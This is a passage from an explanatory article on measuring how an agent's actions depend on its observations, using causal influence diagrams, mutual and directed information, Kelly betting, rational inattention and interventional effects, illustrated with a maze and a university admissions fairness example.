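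After we delete the link from gender, the path race → high school → predicted grade remains, so race can have a response incentive. But race has no value of information, because when we add an arrow from race to the predicted grade and run the test, the high school blocks every path through which race could provide more information about the grade.

Everitt and colleagues then consider hiding the high school from the model. There is no longer a directed path from race to the prediction, so there can be no response incentive. But race could now have value of information, because it is evidence about the hidden school.

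Here is an invented example of the reversal. Suppose two racial groups are the same size, and 80% of the first and 20% of the second attend a strong school, while the rest attend a weak one. Students from the strong school pass 90% of the time and students from the weak school 30% of the time. The model predicts whether each student passes.

| The model sees | Best prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
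| High school | Pass for the strong school, fail for the weak one | 80% |
| High school and race | The same | 80% |
| Neither | Pass for everyone | 60% |
| Race only | Pass for the first group, fail for the second | 68% |

Adding race as an input doesn't improve the model's accuracy if the school is already an input, but improves it by 8 percentage points if the school is hidden. However, at least 60% of students would attend a different school if they belonged to the other group, so a model that uses the school would give them a different prediction. Hiding the school removes this dependence on race but lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points.

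### Counterfactual fairness

Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017 that a decision is *counterfactually fair* if changing a person's race, or another sensitive attribute, would not change the decision. For an attribute A, the condition is

P(D_a′ = d | o, a) = P(D = d | o, a)

for every decision d, every set of observations o that can occur with a, and every pair of values a and a′. D_a′ is the decision that the system would have made about the same person if A had been a′.

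*Agent Incentives* proves that, with a single decision, every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute if and only if the attribute has a response incentive. Where race has a response incentive, a model can avoid counterfactual unfairness only by giving up some accuracy. In the grades example, a model that can see an applicant's gender could base its prediction on it, but can be just as accurate without doing so.

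If the university hides the high school from the model, race becomes useful to the model, and any other input that correlates with race, as a postcode might, could bring the unfairness back. Checking the value of information for hidden attributes can reveal this risk before anyone adds such an input.

Some people dispute that counterfactual fairness is the right standard. Carey describes an argument by Silvia Chiappa about admissions at Berkeley, which rejected women more often than men because women more often applied to departments with low admission rates. Gender did affect the outcome, but Chiappa argues that an effect through applicants' own choice of department is not unfair as far as the college is concerned. On this view, we have to judge each path from the attribute to the decision separately. Someone could then reasonably object to the path from race through high school, since children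 rarely choose their schools freely.

### More than one decision

Most agents act more than once. Suppose the agent stops at the entrance to the maze, where it can see only the floor, and presses one of two buttons. At the fork it can no longer see the floor, but it can see the pill and a light that shows which button it pressed. The payoff depends only on the pill and which way the agent turns.

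With several decisions, deleting one information link can make another nonrequisite, so we have to repeat the test until every remaining link passes. Before any deletion, the floor seems relevant to the choice of button, because the button can affect the payoff through the turn and the floor is evidence about where the pill is. But the light is nonrequisite at the fork, because the agent can see the pill. Once we delete the arrow from button to turn, no utility is downstream of the button, so the floor becomes nonrequisite too. The order of deletion doesn't affect the final graph.

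Van Merwijk and colleagues proved in 2022 that repeated pruning is a complete test for *soluble* graphs. A graph is soluble if we can order the decisions so that the agent can choose its best rule at each one without knowing what rules it followed earlier. To check this, we give each decision an extra parent that stands for its rule. The rules for earlier decisions must be d-separated from the utilities downstream of the current decision, given that decision and its observations. A graph with one decision is always soluble, and so is any graph in which the agent remembers everything it has seen and done. A graph can also be soluble if the agent forgets something. For example, the maze with the buttons is soluble although the agent forgets the floor, because the floor doesn't matter once the agent sees the pill.

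Under the theorem, an observed structure node in a soluble graph has positive value in some model if and only if its information link survives the pruning. This was harder to prove than the single-decision case because a later decision can make up for information missing from an earlier one. Suppose an agent sees a coin before each of two decisions and scores 1 if the second decision matches the coin. The agent doesn't need to see the coin before the first decision.

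The proof avoids this by giving the later decision a second task. Suppose, for example, that there are two closed boxes, numbered 0 and 1, each containing a random bit. The agent first chooses a box to look into. It then names a box and states what is in it, scoring 1 if the content is right and another 1 if the named box matches the coin. An agent that sees the coin before both decisions looks into the matching box and always scores 2. If it sees the coin only before the second decision, it looks into the wrong box half the time and then has to guess the matching box's content, so it averages 1.75, which is 0.25 less than when it sees the coin early.

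The theorem doesn't cover an agent's memory of its own past decisions. Suppose an agent sets two switches, one after the other, and scores 1 if they are in the same position. The first switch passes the graphical test as an observation for the second decision, since it directly affects the score. But remembering its position doesn't raise the score the agent can achieve, because the agent can plan from the start to set both switches to "up".

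For response incentives, Carey suggests looking at one decision at a time and treating the others as structure nodes. If the test rules out a response incentive for that decision, there is none, whatever rules the agent follows at the others. If the test allows one, that is weaker evidence, because the incentive may exist only when the agent follows a poor rule at another decision.

### When the agent forgets something it needs

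If the pill at the fork is covered, the agent sees only the light. The light is its only information about the floor it saw at the entrance, and what the light means depends on the rule it followed there. When the left light is on, the agent should turn left if its rule was to press the left button for sand, and right if its rule was to press it for grass. Either convention earns 0.9, but the agent earns only 0.1 if it follows one at the entrance and the other at the fork. We can't choose the best rule for the fork without knowing the rule for the entrance, so the graph is *insoluble*. In this maze, remembering a past decision is worth 0.4, because without the light the agent could only guess.

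*Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) analyses a simpler version in which the first decision sees a coin and the second has to match it. Remembering the first decision raises the expected score from 0.5 to 1. Earlier graphical tests could not settle whether memory could be valuable on this graph. The 2022 theorem doesn't apply to insoluble graphs or to remembered decisions. Lee and Bareinboim (2020) published a more powerful test for proving that observations are worthless. It doesn't prove that observing the first decision is worthless here, but nobody knew whether the test was complete.

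Carey, Lee and Evans proved that one of the main conditions in the 2020 test is necessary. Their theorem covers graphs in which every decision can affect the outcome, every observation passes the test for a single decision, and each observation can, roughly, provide information about the outcome that the other observations and decisions in the whole problem don't already provide. On such a graph, any observation can be material, including a remembered decision. The two switches fail the last requirement because, under a fixed plan, the position of the first switch is known in advance.

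They could not show that the remaining conditions are also necessary. To prove that an observation can be valuable, one has to find numbers that prevent the agent from getting the same information elsewhere. In some insoluble graphs, the agent can hide the information in its other decisions, for example by making two of them agree when a bit is 0 and differ when it is 1. A later decision can then recover the bit by comparing the two, so observing it directly adds no value. In 2024 it was still an open question whether the 2020 test is complete. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) extends the models to include decisions that recur over time and limits on what an agent can choose.

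### What the arrows leave out

Graphical tests give a definite answer only when they rule something out. Carey notes that nobody has established how often an incentive that a graph permits is present. The arrows also don't show how strong an incentive is. If the agent can't see the pill, a floor that matches it 51% of the time is worth 0.01 and a floor that matches it 90% of the time is worth 0.4, but the two mazes have the same diagram. An auditor deciding which of several permitted dependences to worry about will need a numerical measure of how strong each one is.

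The tests also require the analyst to know the causal structure, and a missing arrow can make a useful observation look worthless. If gender affected grades in a way the university's diagram left out, the test would wrongly rule out gender. If an arrow between two structure nodes is in doubt, including it is safer, because an extra arrow there can only make the test rule out less. An extra information link is more dangerous because it can make the test rule out a useful observation. If an analyst draws an arrow from pill to turn when the agent can't see the pill, the test will rule out the floor, which is the only useful thing the agent can see.

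Everitt and colleagues argue that this problem is less serious for artificial systems than for most subjects of causal analysis, because many of the arrows follow from how the designers built the system and its objective. This argument is most convincing for the inputs and the scoring rule, and less so for causal relationships outside the system, such as how race affects schooling. Diagrams with fixed arrows are also poorly suited to representing causal relationships that change over time or exist only in some circumstances. If an analyst has enough experimental data to measure directly how a system responds to race, the diagram may be unnecessary.

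## Mutual information: how many bits reach the action

A causal influence diagram can show that an action may depend on an observation, but not how strongly. Mutual information measures the strength in bits. An analyst can estimate it from a log of observations and actions, without a utility function or causal graph. But because mutual information ignores causal structure, it can be high when the observation does not influence the action, and zero when the observation helps determine it.

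### Bits in the maze

The agent that follows the pill goes left half the time, so its turn has an entropy of 1 bit. Once we know where the pill is, we know the turn and no entropy is left, so the turn shares 1 bit with the pill. If we know only the floor, we can predict the turn with 90% accuracy, which leaves an entropy of

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

The turn therefore shares 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits with the floor, even though this agent ignores the floor.

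One way to correct for this is to ask what the floor reveals about the turn once we already know the pill. *Conditional mutual information* measures this. With A for the turn, P for the pill and F for the floor, it is

I(A; F | P) = H(A | P) − H(A | P, F)

For the agent that follows the pill, both terms on the right are 0, so the floor adds nothing.

| Agent | Pill alone | Floor alone | Pill, given the floor | Floor, given the pill |
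|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the pill | 1 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Follows the floor | 0.53 | 1 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns correctly identify which observation each agent uses. They can do so only because the pill and the floor disagree on one walk in ten. As the match gets closer, the evidence disappears. For the agent that follows the pill, the figures are:

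| How often the floor matches the pill | Floor alone | Pill, given the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 99% | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 |

The agent's rule is the same in every row, and the pill determines every turn. A conditional figure of 0.08 bits therefore reflects how rarely the floor is wrong, not a weak influence of the pill. When the floor is never wrong, both conditional figures are 0, and an agent that follows the pill produces the same log as one that follows the floor. No calculation on that log can tell the two agents apart, so somebody would have to change the floor without moving the pill.

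### An action that depends on two bits together

The opposite failure occurs in the maze with the lamp and the bell, where the agent must observe both to know where the pill is. An agent that always works out where the pill is will go left on half the walks with the lamp on and half the walks with it off, so its turn shares 0 bits with the lamp. It shares 0 bits with the bell for the same reason. But once we know the state of either one, we can predict the turn exactly from the other, so each observation shares 1 bit with the turn when we condition on the other observation.

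An analyst looking at one observation at a time would conclude that this agent uses neither. Looking at pairs doesn't always solve the problem. If an agent goes left whenever an even number of ten independent lamps are on, any nine of the lamps share 0 bits with its turn, but all ten together share 1 bit.

### Redundancy and synergy

The bits that two observations jointly share with an action always add up if we count them one observation at a time:

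I(A; P, F) = I(A; P) + I(A; F | P)

For the agent that follows the pill, this gives 1 + 0 bits if we start with the pill and 0.53 + 0.47 if we start with the floor. Adding the separate figures, 1 and 0.53, would count 0.53 bits twice. Information available from either observation alone is *redundant*, and information available only from both together, as with the lamp and the bell, is *synergistic*.

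*Partial information decomposition* splits the total into four parts: the redundant part R, the parts U₁ and U₂ that only one observation supplies, and the synergistic part S. They satisfy

- I(A; X₁) = R + U₁
- I(A; X₂) = R + U₂
- I(A; X₁, X₂) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

There are only three equations for the four unknown parts, but none of the parts can be negative, and in the mazes so far that is enough to determine all four.

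| Agent and maze | Redundant | Only from the pill | Only from the floor | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the pill, 90% match | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows the pill, 100% match | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the maze with the lamp and the bell, the whole bit is synergistic.

Other cases are ambiguous. Suppose an agent sees two signs and makes two turns. Each sign has one of two letters and one of two colours. In one maze, the signs always show the same letter but have independent colours. The agent's first turn depends on the letter and its second on whether the colours match, so 1 bit is redundant and 1 bit is synergistic. In another maze, the letters are independent and each turn depends on a different sign's letter, so each sign supplies 1 bit of its own. In both mazes, each sign shares 1 bit with the pair of turns, and both signs together share 2 bits. The three equations can't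 distinguish these mazes, so researchers have to add a definition of redundancy. They have proposed several, which don't always agree.

Conditional mutual information has the same ambiguity. I(A; X₁ | X₂) equals U₁ + S, so it excludes redundant information but includes synergistic information. A positive value means that the first observation adds information about the action beyond what the second provides, but that information may be available only when the two are combined.

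### When actions affect later observations

Agents that act repeatedly often see the results of their own actions. Suppose a light at the entrance to the maze shows which way the agent turned on its last walk, but the agent ignores the light and tosses a coin each time. Over 100 walks, the sequence of lights and the sequence of turns share 99 bits, because each light after the first copies the previous turn. All of this information runs from the turns to the lights.

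*Directed information*, which James Massey defined in 1990, separates the two directions. For observations O₁, …, Oₙ and actions A₁, …, Aₙ, it is

I(Oⁿ → Aⁿ) = Σ I(O₁, …, Oᵢ ; Aᵢ | A₁, …, Aᵢ₋₁), summed over i

Each term is the number of bits that the observations so far reveal about the current action, beyond what earlier actions reveal. Permuter's *FSCs with and without feedback via directed information* works out an example like the one with the light. Once we know the earlier turns, the light adds no information about the current turn, so the directed information from lights to turns is 0.

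The rest of the shared information runs the other way. Permuter, Kim and Weissman (2009), in *Interpretations of Directed Information in Portfolio Theory, Data Compression, and Hypothesis Testing*, state the general law:

I(Oⁿ; Aⁿ) = I(Oⁿ → Aⁿ) + I(Aⁿ⁻¹ → Oⁿ)

The last term counts what past actions reveal about each new observation. With the light, the law gives 99 = 0 + 99.

Feedback can mislead an analyst even about a single walk. Suppose the agent remembers its last turn and repeats it 90% of the time. The light then matches the next turn 90% of the time, so the two share 0.53 bits, although the agent still ignores the light. Directed information is again 0, because we could predict the next turn equally well from the previous turn alone.

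But an agent with no memory that reads the light and does what it shows 90% of the time would produce exactly the same log. Its directed information is also 0, although the light influences every turn. This is the same problem as with the floor that always matches the pill, because the light is a perfect copy of the last turn. If the light is wrong on one walk in ten, directed information can distinguish the two kinds of agent. It is 0.47 bits per walk for an agent that always does what the light shows, and still 0 for the agent that relies on memory.

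*Transfer entropy* is a closely related measure that many scientists use for time series. It is the number of bits that the past of one series provides about the next step of another, beyond what the second series' own past provides. Schreiber introduced it in *Measuring Information Transfer* because comparing one series with a delayed copy of another cannot distinguish information that passes between them from information they share because of a common history. Massey's formula is more suitable for an agent that observes and then acts within the same step, because it includes the current observation.

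Neither measure establishes cause and effect. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) stresses that transfer entropy, although it has a direction, still measures observed correlation. In the original maze, if the analyst leaves the pill out of the log, the directed information from floor to turn is 0.53 bits per walk for an agent that follows the pill.

Calling these quantities a flow of information is also problematic. *Information Flows?* (2015) argues that transfer entropy attributes to one source influences that belong to several sources jointly. Suppose an agent repeats its last turn when the lamp is on and switches when it is off. The directed information from lamp to turn is 1 bit per walk, yet the lamp alone shares no bits with the turn. The bit is synergistic, meaning that it depends on the lamp and the agent's previous turn together, so attributing it to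 the lamp alone is misleading.

Permuter and colleagues show that directed information determines how quickly errors decline in a statistical test of whether one series depends on another in this forward-looking sense. If the analyst fixes an acceptable chance of missing a real dependence, the chance of reporting one that doesn't exist roughly halves with each additional bit of directed information in the log.

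Estimating it can require a very long log. Each walk through the maze has one of four combinations of pill and floor and one of two turns, so ten walks have 8¹⁰, or about a billion, possible histories. An analyst can't count how often each one occurs, so they usually condition on only the last few steps. Anything the agent remembers from before then can look like an effect of the observations. *Directed Information* (2026) surveys estimators that range from direct counting to neural networks.

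### When a bit has a fixed value

Mutual information does not depend on what the agent wants, so in general it cannot equal the value of an observation in Howard's sense. Gambling is an exception. *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) considers a gambler who receives tips over a noisy private wire and reinvests all winnings.

Suppose a bookmaker offers even odds on which arm of the maze contains the pill, and a gambler can see only the floor. Betting everything on each walk maximises expected wealth, which grows by a factor of 1.8 per walk. But the gambler loses everything the first time the floor is wrong, and has only a 35% chance of surviving ten walks. A gambler who instead stakes a fraction ℓ multiplies wealth by 1 + ℓ after a win and by 1 − ℓ after a loss. Over many walks, the growth rate in doublings per walk approaches

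G = 0.9 log₂(1 + ℓ) + 0.1 log₂(1 − ℓ)

This is largest when ℓ = 0.8, and then

G = 0.9 log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.53

This equals the number of bits the floor shares with the pill. Nine wins and one loss multiply the gambler's wealth by 1.8⁹ × 0.2, or about 40.

The general derivation is short. Suppose outcome x has probability p(x), and a winning bet on it returns 1/p(x) times the stake, which makes the odds fair. After seeing a tip y, the gambler puts a fraction b(x | y) of the money on each outcome. The growth rate is

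G = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [b(x | y) / p(x)]

The best choice is b(x | y) = p(x | y), so the gambler bets on each outcome in proportion to its probability given the tip. Substituting this gives

G = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x | y) / p(x)] = I(X; Y)

Without tips, the best growth rate at fair odds is 0, so the tips raise it by their mutual information with the outcome. In Howard's terms, this increase is the value of information for an agent whose utility is the logarithm of its wealth.

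The result also holds for unfair odds, as long as the bookmaker keeps no share of the stakes. Good odds on unlikely outcomes raise the growth rate by the same amount with or without tips, so the difference is still I(X; Y). Kelly also points out that the gambler ignores the posted odds when betting. If the bookmaker takes a cut, the formulas are more complicated and the difference no longer simply equals I(X; Y).

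It also fails if the gambler can't reinvest. Kelly imagines a man whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not his winnings. He should stake the whole dollar each week on the bet with the highest expected return. Suppose he bets at even odds in the earlier maze, where the pill is on the left 95% of the time, and sees only the near patch of floor. The patch is worth nothing to him because it never changes his bet. But it carries 0.115 bits about the pill, and would add 0.115 doublings per bet to the growth of a reinvesting gambler's wealth, because she can adjust the size of her stake to every shift in probability.

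When outcomes are related over time, directed information replaces mutual information. Permuter and colleagues analyse races between two horses in which the last winner tends to win again. In the maze, suppose the pill stays in the same arm from one walk to the next 90% of the time, and after each bet the gambler learns where it was. Past results alone allow a growth rate of 0.53. Seeing the floor before each bet raises this to 0.74, a gain of only 0.21, because the floor partly duplicates the information in past results. A gambler with a list of all the floors in advance would gain more, since tomorrow's floor is evidence about today's pill. Directed information excludes this evidence from the future, which mutual information between the whole sequences includes. For stock market investors, whose returns are less all-or-nothing than a gambler's, directed information is only an upper limit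 on what the tips can add.

### Organisms that hedge their bets

Populations of organisms also grow by multiplication. Bergstrom and Lachmann's *The fitness value of information* models plants or animals that live for one year and must develop early into one of two forms. Each form survives in only one kind of year, such as wet or dry. A lineage that always develops into the same form dies out in the first bad year, so selection favours lineages that produce both forms, in proportion to how often each kind of year occurs.

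If wet years have probability p and survivors leave w₁ offspring in wet years and w₂ in dry ones, the best log growth rate without a forecast is

p log₂(p w₁) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p) w₂)

With a perfect forecast, every organism develops into the right form, and the growth rate is p log₂ w₁ + (1 − p) log₂ w₂. This exceeds the growth rate without a forecast by the entropy of the weather, which is also the mutual information between the weather and a perfect forecast. The offspring numbers w₁ and w₂ cancel out of this gain. By contrast, the forecast raises expected offspring in a single year by the smaller of p w₁ and (1 − p) w₂, which depends on both numbers.

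This exact match holds only if the wrong form is fatal. Suppose instead that the wrong form only halves the number of offspring. If wet and dry years are equally common, a perfect forecast carries 1 bit but adds only 0.415 bits of growth. If 90% of years are wet, the lineage does best without a forecast by always producing the wet form. A perfect forecast then carries 0.47 bits but adds only 0.1 bits of growth. A weak forecast that changes no organism's best form would add no growth.

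A weak forecast can also raise growth by the full amount of information it carries. When the two kinds of year are equally common, a forecast that is right 60% of the time carries 0.029 bits and raises growth by 0.029 bits. Bergstrom and Lachmann show that the gain in growth equals the information whenever the population does best to produce every form both with and without the forecast. The forecast then changes only the proportions of the forms, much as a gambler changes only the size of each bet.

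They also prove that a perfect forecast can never raise a lineage's log growth rate by more than the forecast's entropy, however many offspring each response yields. A lineage that can't see the forecast can still produce each response as often as the forecast would call for it. In a year whose forecast has probability p, at least a fraction p of this lineage happens to make the right response, so its log growth rate that year is at most log₂(1/p) below that of a lineage that responds to the forecast. The average of log₂(1/p) is the entropy.

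*The Value of Information for Populations in Varying Environments* (Rivoire and Leibler, 2010) shows that mutual information limits the gain in a population's growth rate only if every organism receives the same forecast. Suppose wet and dry years are equally common, each organism takes a form suited to one or the other, and the wrong form is fatal. If each organism has its own sensor that is right 90% of the time, about 90% of a large population survives each year, compared with 50% without sensors. The gain is log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85 bits, although each sensor provides only 0.53 bits of information about the weather. If the whole population relied on one such sensor, a wrong reading would affect every organism at once, and the population could gain at most 0.53 bits.

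*Individual Sensing can Gain more Fitness than its Information* (Kobayashi and Sughiyama, 2018) proved that a population does at least as well on average when each organism has its own sensor as when all share one of the same accuracy. The organisms that happen to get correct readings leave more descendants, so selection adds to what the sensors provide. In the paper's simulations of cells that switch between two nutrients, a shared signal sometimes did better over a particular history, when it happened to be right at the important times.

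Some of the bits an organism shares with its surroundings may not affect its survival. In *The Physics of Life*, Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025) use *semantic information* to mean only the bits that do. To measure it, researchers scramble part of the connection between a simulated organism and its environment and see whether the organism does worse. In a model of a foraging organism, adding noise to the food sensor did not change expected lifetime until the noise passed a threshold, after which lifetime fell steadily.

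### Paying for each bit

So far information has been free. In 2003 the economist Christopher Sims proposed a model, now known as *rational inattention*, in which people pay for the information that their actions use. If O is everything the agent could observe and λ is the price of a bit, the agent chooses the policy that maximises

expected utility − λ · I(O; A)

The charge is for all the observations together, so it doesn't count redundant information twice. Peng, Genewein and colleagues (2018), in *An information-theoretic on-line update principle for perception-action coupling*, give the solution as a pair of equations. In terms of λ they are

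π(a | o) = p(a) · 2^(U(o, a)/λ) / Z(o)

p(a) = Σ P(o) π(a | o)

Z(o) makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the second equation, p(a) is how often the agent takes action a overall. Since each equation uses the result of the other, one usually starts with a guess and alternates between them until the values stop changing.

In the maze, symmetry makes this unnecessary. Suppose the agent can see the pill but is penalized for the information it uses. The two arms are equally good on average, so p(a) = 1/2 for each, and the agent turns toward the pill with probability 2^(1/λ) / (2^(1/λ) + 1).

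| Price of a bit | Chance of reaching the pill | Bits used | Score after paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 94% | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 67% | 0.08 | 0.58 |

With a penalty of 0.5 per bit, an agent that used the full bit would always reach the pill but would net only 0.5, no more than it would get by tossing a coin. It does better to use 0.28 bits and miss one pill in five. An observer who didn't know about the penalty might wrongly conclude that this agent has a faulty sensor or doesn't want the pill very much.

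If the pill is on the left 95% of the time, the agent uses no information at this penalty and always goes left. It starts to look at the pill only when the penalty drops below about 0.24 per bit.

Later versions of the model penalize different quantities. Naftali Tishby and Daniel Polani's *information-to-go*, from 2011, covers all the future steps of an agent's life. It includes both the information in the agent's decisions and the information in how the environment responds (Archer, Catenacci Volpi and colleagues, *A space of goals*, 2021). Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun's 2013 model uses the idea of free energy from thermodynamics and penalizes the agent for departing from a default way of behaving. The size of the penalty depends heavily on the default. An agent that always goes left uses 0 bits of information about its surroundings, but if the default is to toss a coin, its penalty is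 a full bit on every walk. Peng and colleagues show that if the agent can choose the default with the smallest penalty, the penalty becomes mutual information again.

Archer and colleagues study agents that cross a grid to a goal and are penalized for the information they use. These agents sometimes prefer a longer route that requires few decisions to a shorter one that requires many. An agent may therefore take a detour to use less information, even when nothing blocks the direct route.

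Peng and colleagues put separate penalties on the information used for seeing and for acting. In their example, an animal sees the size of another animal and must decide whether to hunt it or flee. Each kind of small prey requires its own hunting method, medium-sized prey can all be hunted the same way, and the large animals are all predators. The penalties make it wasteful to tell predators apart, since the right response is always to flee, but telling small animals apart is still worthwhile. After about 50,000 steps, a neural network that learnt from one encounter at a time reached the same net score as the exact solution.

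The same reasoning applies to which distinctions an agent needs. Walsh (2026), in *Support sufficiency as action-sufficient compression*, shows that an agent can merge two situations without losing utility exactly when they have the same best action. In the original maze, the four combinations of pill and floor reduce to two. Merging situations with different best actions can lose utility. In Walsh's example, a system is 90% confident in both of two situations, but the evidence comes from a sound source in one and a fragile source in the other. Acting has a utility of 0.50 in the first situation and −0.10 in the second, while checking before acting has a utility of 0.35 in both. If the situations are equally common, a system that sees only its confidence should always check, and loses 0.075 on average compared with one that also sees the source.

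*Simultaneous Perception-Action Design via Invariant Finite Belief Sets* (Hibbard, Tanaka and Topcu, 2021) penalizes directed information for agents that act over time. The penalty at each step covers only what a new observation adds to earlier ones, and the agent chooses what to look at as well as what to do. The practical motive is that perception takes a lot of computation. The paper cites an autonomous driving experiment in which perception took over 94% of the computing time.

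### Bits and control

An observation can also be measured by how much control it gives the agent over the outcome. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth conjectured that observing N more bits allows a system to perform at most N more bits of optimisation. To make this precise, suppose the system receives a random goal G and chooses its action based on G and its observation O. The action and observation together determine the outcome Y. The number of bits of optimisation is the largest possible value of I(G; Y), the amount of information the outcome gives about the goal. For example, a system that can reliably produce any one of eight outcomes performs 3 bits of optimisation.

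Wentworth's first example uses exclusive-or. The observation is a fair random bit, the action is 0 or 1, and the outcome is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. A system that sees the bit can choose the outcome, but for one that doesn't, 0 and 1 are equally likely whatever it does. Observing 1 bit therefore adds exactly 1 bit of optimisation, as the conjecture allows.

Wentworth then found a counterexample. Suppose an action consists of a guess at a random 50-bit password and a million-bit message. If the guess is right, the outcome is the message; otherwise the outcome is 0. A system that doesn't know the password has a 2⁻⁵⁰ chance of guessing it, so on average it gets about a billionth of a bit through. If it observes the password, it can choose all million bits of the outcome, so observing 50 bits adds about a million bits of optimisation.

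Seeing a single bit can roughly double how much information a system gets through to the outcome. Suppose a system sends a million-bit message, and the outcome equals the message if the message's last digit matches a hidden random bit, and is 0 otherwise. A system that sees the hidden bit can always match it, so it gets nearly a million bits through every time. Without seeing it, the system matches only half the time and averages about half a million bits.

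The conjecture is therefore false, but some people have replied that the example depends on a world that somebody has already arranged like a lock. A person with a bank password can do a lot with a few bits because the bank, the account and the money already exist, so on this view most of the optimisation happened when somebody built the system. A related objection is that a switch that opens or closes a thousand doors at once still gives its user only two outcomes to choose from. That is true of the switch, but the password allows a choice among 2^1,000,000 outcomes.

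A more careful version of the reply counts what the agent must know about the world's rules. One commentator modelled the world as a tape of bits that evolves by reversible steps. To use a password there, the agent must also know which bits the lock compares and which it moves. Written out in full, this knowledge takes more bits than the agent can control. But regular rules, such as the laws of nature, have much shorter descriptions, so the argument does not restore the conjecture. It does explain why an agent needs a suitable environment to gain a lot from a few bits.

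The counterexample is compatible with an older result that seems to contradict it, the *law of requisite variety* from cybernetics. Rivoire and Leibler describe this law, under which the value of a measurement for control is at most its mutual information with the disturbance that the controller has to counteract. The law limits how much uncertainty about the outcome a controller can remove. Without the password, the outcome is nearly always 0, so there is almost no uncertainty to remove. The password adds a wide choice of outcomes, which the law doesn't cover.

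### Gathering information and gathering food

Even though a few bits can have such large effects, an agent that collects as much information as possible does not always do best. Agarwala, Chiel and Thomas (2010), in *Information Maximization Fails to Maximize Expected Utility in a Simple Foraging Model*, showed this with a creature searching for food on a ring of sites. The food source moves one site clockwise or one site anticlockwise, each with probability x, and otherwise stays put, where x is between 1/4 and 1/3. The creature can jump to any site. In the version they solve exactly, the creature learns its distance from the source but not the direction.

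Suppose that x = 0.3 and the creature knows where the source was a moment ago. If it goes to that site, it has a 40% chance of landing on the source, but it gains only 0.97 bits on average, because when the source is one step away it can't tell on which side. If it goes one site to the right instead, its distance from the source will be 0, 1 or 2, and each distance identifies a different site. It then gains 1.57 bits on average and always learns where the source is, but has only a 30% chance of landing on it.

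Agarwala and colleagues compared three strategies: always maximising information, always going to the most likely site, and mixing the two rules. The first gave the creature the most information on average at every value of x. It also obtained the most food when the source's movement was most random, where x is close to 1/3 and the creature loses little by stepping to one side. But the mixed strategy obtained the most food when the source was most predictable, and going to the most likely site obtained the most at intermediate levels of predictability.

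## Interventional dependence: what changes when an observation is changed

Interventional dependence is how much an agent's actions change when an experimenter changes one observation and leaves the others the same. Suppose the type of floor in a maze always matches the location of a pill. We then can't tell from records of past walks whether the agent follows the floor or the pill. An experimenter can find out by replacing the grass with sand, leaving the pill where it is, and watching which way the agent turns.

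### The basic measure

To measure how much an action depends on an observation X, we set X to one value, see how often the agent takes each action, then set X to another value and compare. The maze has only two actions, so it is enough to compare how often the agent goes left:

change = | P(left | do(X = x)) − P(left | do(X = x′)) |

With more than two actions, we add up the absolute differences for all of them and halve the sum. A change of 0 means the agent takes every action as often as before, and a change of 1 means it takes none of the actions under one setting that it takes under the other.

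| Agent | Change when we move the pill | Change when we relay the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the pill | 1 | 0 |
| Follows the floor | 0 | 1 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 0 |

These figures are the same whether the floor normally matches the pill on 50%, 90% or 100% of walks, because the experimenter breaks the match.

### What happens to the other observations

Changing one observation sometimes changes another. Take the variant in which the builder places the pill first and then lays the matching floor 90% of the time. If we choose the pill's side before the builder lays the floor, an agent that follows the floor goes left on 90% of walks with the pill on the left and 10% of walks with the pill on the right, so moving the pill changes the probability of going left by 0.8. If we also fix the floor, moving the pill makes no difference to this agent.

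Statisticians call the 0.8 the *total effect* of the pill and the 0 its *controlled direct effect*. The *natural direct effect* is the effect of moving the pill while laying the floor the builder would have laid if the pill had stayed where it was. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Schamberg, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows why such distinctions are needed, using the example of a contraceptive pill suspected of causing blood clots. Pregnancy also causes clots, so the contraceptive could raise the risk directly while lowering it by preventing pregnancy, and the total effect could be near zero even if both of these effects were large.

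The total effect is needed to predict what the agent will do if pills start to appear in different places, while a direct effect is needed to find out what the agent is looking at. Fixing the other observations also reveals dependence that averaging over them would hide. In the lamp and bell example, switching the lamp changes nothing on average but reverses the turn if the bell stays the same.

### Average, largest and single-case changes

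Suppose a red light at the entrance comes on during one walk in a thousand, and the agent stops whenever it is on. The largest change between two settings of the light is 1, because turning the light on raises the probability of stopping from 0 to 1. The average change is much smaller. If we replace each reading of the light with one from a randomly chosen walk, the agent behaves differently only 0.2% of the time.

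The largest change shows whether the light could ever make the agent act differently, while the average shows how much of the agent's everyday behaviour depends on the light. Schamberg and colleagues similarly distinguish the effect of winning the lottery on a person's spending, which is large, from the effect of the lottery on spending in general, which is close to zero because so few people win. Measures in bits usually describe the general effect. For example, the red light shares only 0.011 bits with the agent's behaviour.

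One proposal is to still measure the effect in bits, but separately for each value of the observation. For example, we compare what the agent does when we set the light to "on" with what it does when the light varies naturally. Turning the light on has an effect of about 10 bits, and turning it off has an effect of 0.0014 bits. The average, weighted by how often each value occurs, is again 0.011 bits.

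Neither kind of measure can show whether an observation made the difference on a particular occasion. *Measuring Sample Path Causal Influences with Relative Entropy* (Schamberg and Coleman, 2018) distinguishes the questions of whether dieting affects weight, which diets affect it, and whether eating salad made a particular person lose weight. The last question is counterfactual. The agent that tosses a private coin to decide whether to walk toward the pill or away from it has an interventional change of 0, but on any single walk, moving the pill would have reversed its turn.

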